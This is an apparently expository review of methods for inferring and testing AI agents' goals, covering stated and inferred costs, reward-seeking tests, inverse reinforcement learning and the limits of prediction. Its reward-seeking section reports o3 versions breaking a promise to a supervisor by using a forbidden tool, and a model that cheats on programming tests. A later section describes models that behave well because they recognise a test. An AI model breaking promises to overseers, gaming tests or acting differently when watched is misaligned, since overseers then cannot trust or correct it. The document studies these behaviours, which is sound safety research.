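defer: cost of deferring

The researchers inferred the costs that best explained each model's decisions and also asked each model to state its own. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
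| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The comparison is biased toward the inferred costs, because they appear to be scored on the same decisions that Yamin and colleagues used to infer them. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, so a rule that always predicts deferral would do well there too. Still, the stated costs often matched the models' decisions poorly, and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning they did worse than random guessing among the three options.

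Yamin and colleagues also used the inferred costs to predict how much each model's losses would fall if it were told the true probability of disease. These predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvements. When they instead told the models which costs to use, the correlation was 0.56. They got correlations of 0.75 and 0.91 when they inferred the costs again from decisions made under the new prompts, but that uses the behavior they were trying to predict.

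The first prediction failed partly because stating a probability in the prompt also changed the costs the models seemed to be using. The models deferred less often, as if they assigned a higher cost to deferring. The inferred costs therefore describe a model under one prompt, and even a purely factual addition to that prompt can make them inaccurate.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five leading models, which they don't name. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, which gave a ranking of its preferences. The researchers then used rank correlations to measure how well the rankings predicted other behavior.

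- When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice followed their preferences almost perfectly (0.94 to 0.98).
- The models refused to give advice more often when it involved recipients they liked less (0.57 to 0.83).
- In a reading test where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference.
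- On two sets of agentic tasks, one requiring web searches and other tools and the other involving cybersecurity, no model showed a significant difference.

The first result is the least surprising, because asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The reading test is more informative about goals. A model with the goal of getting money to its preferred recipients should try harder for them, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% in the model with the strongest correlation. The models may already have been trying hard for every recipient, since developers train them to be helpful.

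The agentic result is weak evidence against an effect. Slama and colleagues used only ten recipients per model and ran each task five times per recipient, so they could have missed a small difference. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depends on the recipient. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than success, because a model can put in less effort and still finish the task.

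### Changing beliefs about what is rewarded

During training, a program called a grader often scores a model's answers. A model whose goal is to get high scores from the grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two goals by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership want. They trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the two preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences.

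Højmark and colleagues then tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| What the documents describe | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
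| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

These rates can be turned into a prediction score. Suppose the proposed goal is to please the grader, and this predicts with probability 0.9 that the agent will do whatever the grader rewards. With the two beliefs weighted equally, the late version did what the grader rewards 89% of the time, which gives an average log score of −0.35, above the −0.69 of a coin toss. The early version did so only 58% of the time, which gives −1.03. The early version mostly kept its promise under both beliefs, so neither pleasing the grader nor pleasing the leadership describes it well.

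The test needs to give the grader and another party conflicting wishes. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the wishes of only one party at a time. Models that they had trained to please a different party often inferred that their party wanted the same thing, so the test couldn't identify whom a model was trying to please.

The researchers checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader than with users. The method also detected a change in a copy that had learned to cheat on programming tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization,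 trained it. Changing what the grader was said to prefer shifted the original model's coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86.

The main weakness is that training on the documents creates a new model, so the conclusion applies to the original only if the documents changed the intended beliefs and little else. The effect on honesty also appeared in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify a report. But the evidence that pleasing the grader became more important during training comes from a single training run, so other models may develop differently.

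### Rewards recovered from tuned models

Some researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to tuned language models to recover the goal that the tuning gave them. They can score the inferred reward by how well it agrees with human judgments, how useful it is for training, or how well it fits the tuned model's own behavior.

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2025), Joselowitz and colleagues inferred rewards from models tuned to produce less toxic text. The rewards were up to 85% accurate at predicting human preferences. Because that score measures agreement with human labels, it suggests that the method recovered much of what the tuning was meant to teach, but the tuned model may have learned something else as well. *The Alignment Auditor* (2026) uses Bayesian IRL to keep track of several possible rewards. It then runs a retraining test, which trains a model on the inferred reward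 and checks whether toxicity falls.

To test whether an inferred reward explains the tuned model itself, researchers could predict that model's answers to new prompts. A suitable planner starts from the model as it was before tuning:

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) exp(β r(answer))

Here p₀ is the probability of the answer before tuning and r is the inferred reward. The formula has the same form as the model of worms on a temperature gradient, with the untuned model in place of inertia. Suppose two answers were equally probable before tuning, and their rewards differ by 2. With β = 1, the answer with the higher reward should be about 7.4 times as probable as the other after tuning. The researchers can compare this ratio with the tuned model's actual probabilities. The formula needs to predict better than the untuned model alone, which may already predict most of what the tuned model writes.

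### Reruns and action probabilities

Abels and colleagues ran 100 of their 500 scenarios in each game ten times, which helped them tell random variation from systematic choices. When a model answers immediately, researchers can skip the repeated runs because the software can report the exact probability of each possible action.

This shortcut fails once the model reasons first. The reasoning usually settles the answer, so the probability of the chosen action is then close to 1. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses the frequency of each action across reruns. The probability that a tester needs is an average over all the reasoning that the model might produce:

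p(a|s) = Σ_z p(z|s) p(a|s,z)

Here z is one possible piece of reasoning. Suppose an agent goes left in 70% of reruns, and after each piece of reasoning the probability of its chosen move is almost 1. A model that sees only the state can then reach an average log score of at most −0.61, although an estimate from a single run would put that ceiling at about 0.

Written reasoning can also leak the action being predicted. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text from a different decision, the model tended to favor the action that matched the substituted text. A goal model given the reasoning may therefore get the action from the text instead of predicting it from the goal. A tester who uses the reasoning should give the same text to a behavioral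 clone and report how much of it both models received.

### Prompts and awareness of being tested

The medical study shows how easily a prompt can change an agent's apparent goal. Anyone attributing a goal to a language-model agent therefore has to name the instructions and settings as well as the model. Testing on held-out scenarios isn't enough if they all use the same wording. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they described each game and each persona in only one way. A tester could write several versions of every prompt, fit the reward to behavior under some and predict behavior under the others. The number of versions would then limit how certain the result can be, much as the number of trajectories does for an animal.

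A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues chose to instill beliefs through training partly because a model might treat a grader's preference in the prompt as a trap. In two of their examples, the models behaved well. One identified such a preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. The other was still trying to please a grader, and said that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

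Random held-out cases usually contain the same signs of a test as the training cases, so they don't solve this problem. A reward inferred from the good behavior a model shows during tests will predict more of that good behavior. The tester can instead vary the signs of a test, for example by making some scenarios look like ordinary use, and compare the proposed goal's predictions with those of a rival goal, "do what the tester seems to want." If the proposed goal predicts well only in scenarios that look like tests, the tester shouldn't attribute it to the model in ordinary use.

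## How far past behavior can settle behavior in new settings

A language model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested, because its beliefs have changed even though its goal has not. The same can happen to any agent in an unfamiliar setting, and more records of its past behavior may not help predict what it does there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer with perfect records of an agent's past behavior can conclude about its behavior in new settings.

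Bellot and colleagues make assumptions that favor the observer. The agent always picks the action it expects to maximize a utility the observer knows, such as patients' recovery. It bases its expectations on an internal model of the world, which correctly predicts the effects of every action in the old setting. They call this grounding, and it is a reasonable assumption for an agent that has tried every action there many times. The observer knows those effects too, but doesn't know what the model predicts under other conditions.

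An observer can rule out an action in a new setting if some other action is better under every internal model that fits the agent's past behavior. The agent is weakly predictable in that setting if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two actions, the two definitions are equivalent.

### A known goal and an unpredictable choice

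In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. There are five equally common kinds of patient, who differ in ways the records don't show, such as their attitude to exercise. These differences affect their blood pressure and their response to treatment. Two of the five kinds have blood pressure at a certain level, which we'll call the target.

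The system now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure at the target. The table shows which treatments help each kind of patient in the old setting. It also shows two beliefs the system might have about the new setting.

| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Helped in the old setting by | Helped at the target, belief 1 | Helped at the target, belief 2 |
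|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | B | B | B |
| 2 | Other | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Other | A | B | A |
| 4 | Target | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Other | Neither | B | A |
| **Share helped by A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Share helped by B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs fit everything in the old records. A system with belief 1 will choose treatment B, and one with belief 2 will choose treatment A. The observer knows the system's goal exactly but can't tell which treatment it will choose.

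We can calculate the range of advantages for B over A that fit the records. The second drug changes nothing for patients who already had the target blood pressure. They make up 40% of all patients, and B helped all of them while A helped half, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B's advantage. The records never show the other 60% at the target. The system could believe that B would help all of them and A none, or the reverse, so they could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6.

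B's advantage over A is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. The observer could rule out A only if this whole range were above zero, and B only if it were all below zero. The range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The result depends heavily on how often the new condition occurred in the old data. Suppose it held in a share p of the old cases, whichever treatment the patient got, and B's advantage in those cases was g. If the system knows nothing else about the patient, then

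lowest possible advantage of B = pg − (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than 1/(1 + g). With g = 0.5, the target blood pressure would have to occur in more than two-thirds of the old cases. Even if B had helped every patient at the target and A had helped none, the target blood pressure would have to occur in more than half. Bellot and colleagues' theorem also covers cases where the system has other information about the patient. Whenever their condition fails, some internal model that fits the records would lead the system to choose the other action.

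New layouts and new rules are often the best held-out cases for separating rival goals, but they are also the cases where the agent's beliefs are hardest to infer from the old data.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table shows lower bounds on each treatment's advantage in the medical example. A bound of −1 would mean that the records provide no information.

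| Assumption | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility, accurate model of the old setting, known change | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's probabilities for the old setting may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system knows that 90% of new patients are at the target, but not why | −0.55 | −1.00 |
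| The system knows that something affecting blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the third row, knowing an agent's goal only roughly makes the bounds wider but not useless. If the agent notices only large differences between actions, the observer can rule out an action only when another is better by more than some threshold.

Other assumptions narrow the range. If the system believed that patients at the target were otherwise like everyone else, it would expect A to help 50% of the new patients and B to help all of them, so it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, which allows for differences in one recorded variable, also narrows the range. Records from several settings narrow it too, if the system's internal model is accurate in all of them.

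These are worst-case bounds because they allow any internal model that fits the records, however contrived. Belief 2, for instance, implies that the second drug makes A work for two kinds of patient that A didn't help before and stops B from working for one of them. A tester can often make a sensible guess about what an agent believes, and the guess may well be right, but checking a prediction based on it tests the guess along with the goal and the planner.

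### When the right goal makes the wrong prediction

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the medical system wants patients to recover or that it wants to save money by prescribing A, the cheaper treatment. The saving goal predicts A with probability 0.9. The recovery goal predicts B with a probability of only 0.6, because the tester is unsure what the system believes. The system prescribes A. The probability of the recovery goal falls from 50% to

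0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 31%

If the tester had known that the system expected B to work better, the recovery goal might have predicted B with probability 0.95. The same prescription would then have lowered the goal's probability to about 5%. A failed prediction is therefore evidence against a goal, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much the tester knows about the agent's beliefs.

A tester could use this as an excuse for never giving up an inferred goal. To prevent that, the tester should write down the agent's likely beliefs, with probabilities, before seeing the held-out behavior, and give the agent time to learn, as with the mouse on the ice. If the medical system still prescribes the worse treatment after trying both on many patients who take the second drug, the inferred goal or the planner is probably wrong.

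If the agent is a neural network, the tester may also be able to decode some of its beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports how many of a model's mistaken moves would have been optimal if its decoded map of the grid were accurate. The share ranged from 88.4% in fairly open grids to 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. False beliefs may explain most of the mistakes in some environments and a minority in others. Part of the difference could be chance, though, because more moves are optimal in an open grid whatever the map shows.

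### Inferring a reward from chosen environments

Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs. Most researchers who work on identifying rewards instead assume that the agent and the observer both know how every environment works, and ask how much the agent's behavior reveals about its reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes a shortest path to square x in a maze. The agent may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding too. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is 11 steps away. If its discount factor is 0.9, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ (about 48%) as much as x.

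Amin and Singh then suppose that the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. They first find the most and least rewarding states by letting the agent choose between pairs, many pairs at a time. For each remaining state, they offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If the agent prefers the gamble only when the chance of the best state is above 30%, the state's reward lies 30% of the way from the worst to the best. Each experiment halves the range of possible rewards for every remaining state at once. With 16 states, four experiments would find the best state, four the worst, and seven more would narrow every other reward to within 1% of the full range.

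Even this method can't determine the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, and it can't rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. It also needs an agent that never makes mistakes, because one mistake would send the search into the wrong half of the range.

Real experimenters also can't freely choose where each action leads. For those who can only move the walls of a maze, Amin and Singh propose always choosing the maze guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. This worked in tests on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid where the best square was worth 10, whereas even the best analysis of a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to generalizing from several tasks to new ones.

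### Two environments can be enough

An agent that makes Boltzmann errors reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequency of its errors shows how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show what this leaves open in a single environment. Given the agent's policy π, we can choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

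r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy. The freedom in v is the same as in reward shaping. With n states, it leaves n numbers undetermined.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same reward in a second environment can remove all this freedom except for an added constant. The second environment needs a different discount factor or sufficiently different effects of actions. Suppose a mouse on square 2 can eat a crumb worth c at once, or commit to walking on to cheese worth w, which takes one extra step. If empty squares are worth nothing and β = 1, the log odds that it goes for the cheese are γw − c. With γ = 0.9, it does so 69% of the time, so

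0.9w − c = 0.8

Many rewards satisfy this equation, including w = 2 with c = 1 and w = 4 with c = 2.8. With γ = 0.5, the mouse chooses each food half the time, so 0.5w − c = 0. Together, the two equations give w = 2 and c = 1. If the tester doesn't know β, the equations show only that the cheese is worth twice as much as the crumb.

A tester can't adjust a mouse's patience directly, but can make later rewards count for less by ending trials at random. If the mouse's discount factor is 0.9 and each step ends the trial with probability 4/9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 times as much as an immediate one. The mouse has to experience the random endings for long enough to learn how likely they are.

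The two environments also have to differ enough in their discount factors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two log odds changes the inferred value of the cheese by 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.85, the same error changes it by 2.

Cao and colleagues' exact condition is hard to check. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates it as requiring that no shaping, other than a trivial one, works in both environments at once. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. The unknowns are the values of all n states in each of the two environments, and every combination of a state and an action gives one equation. The reward is identifiable up to a constant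 exactly when the matrix of these equations has

rank = 2n − 1

In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required. Two versions of a 100-square grid, one with noisier agent moves than the other, also passed.

### Predicting without knowing the whole reward

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards stay undetermined no matter how many environments the tester uses. This happens whenever the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather or a market price. An agent that loves rain and one that hates it may behave identically, because neither can affect whether it rains.

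Rolland and colleagues show that a tester can sometimes predict behavior in a changed environment without identifying the specific reward behind it, although Cao and colleagues argue that the specific reward is required. If the tester would learn nothing more about the reward by observing the agent in the new environment, every reward that fits the old behavior predicts the same new behavior. Rolland and colleagues derive another rank condition for when this holds.

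In tests on a grid where wind pushes the agent around, researchers could not identify the full reward, no matter how many agents they observed. But after observing agents under four wind patterns, they could predict the best policy under any other pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, behavior under two low levels of random variation in productivity was enough to predict behavior under a much higher one.

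These results support prediction tests, but they all assume that the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that an agent that maximizes a reward and one that minimizes its opposite still behave identically in every environment. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to a wider family of planners but leave open whether this family describes people better. Skalse doubts that anyone can fully eliminate either ambiguity about the reward or errors in the planner, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

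In practice, testers usually don't know the agent's goal or beliefs for certain. They can still use both lines of research by observing the agent in several environments, giving it time to learn each one, fitting the reward to its behavior in some of them, and predicting its behavior in the rest. They can use the rank conditions to check in advance whether the chosen environments could determine the prediction if the assumed planner is correct.

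### Are goals there to be measured?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always add further conditions to the description of its goal.

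In some cases, behavior reveals nothing about an agent's goal. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese has no best route, so we can't distinguish it from one that wanders at random. Another example is two mice competing for the same cheese. To predict one mouse, we have to model what it expects the other to do, which may depend on what the other expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

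They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different internal mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about internal methods in general, because the classifiers were given only raw weights, and other researchers have decoded useful information from networks' activations.

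Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A tester can accept this, because a prediction score is only meant to measure that fit. The score depends on the candidate goals, the planner, the assumed beliefs and the held-out cases. The tester states all of these, so anyone who repeats the calculation with the same choices and data gets the same number. If "wants cheese" predicts a mouse's choices much better than "wants water", that is a fact about the mouse's behavior, even though people chose the two descriptions.

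Most of their examples then become questions about which cases to test. The tester can distinguish "this piece of cheese" from "any cheese" by swapping the piece for another. If two descriptions predict the same behavior in every setting that matters, the tester can report both. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about a taste for cheese. The two mice are a harder problem, but the tester can make one mouse predictable, as Abels and colleagues did when they gave their language models a scripted partner.

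The objection does count against stronger claims. A high score doesn't show that cheese is the mouse's one true goal, because a description nobody listed might predict its behavior better. We also can't rank two systems by how goal-directed they are if we scored them with different lists of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures for practical use, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

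They would prefer to check whether AI systems are safe by watching how the systems behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. This avoids arguments about what the systems want. But anyone who releases a system because it behaved well in a simulation is also predicting new behavior from old, and has to assume the system will respond to the real setting as it did to the simulated one.
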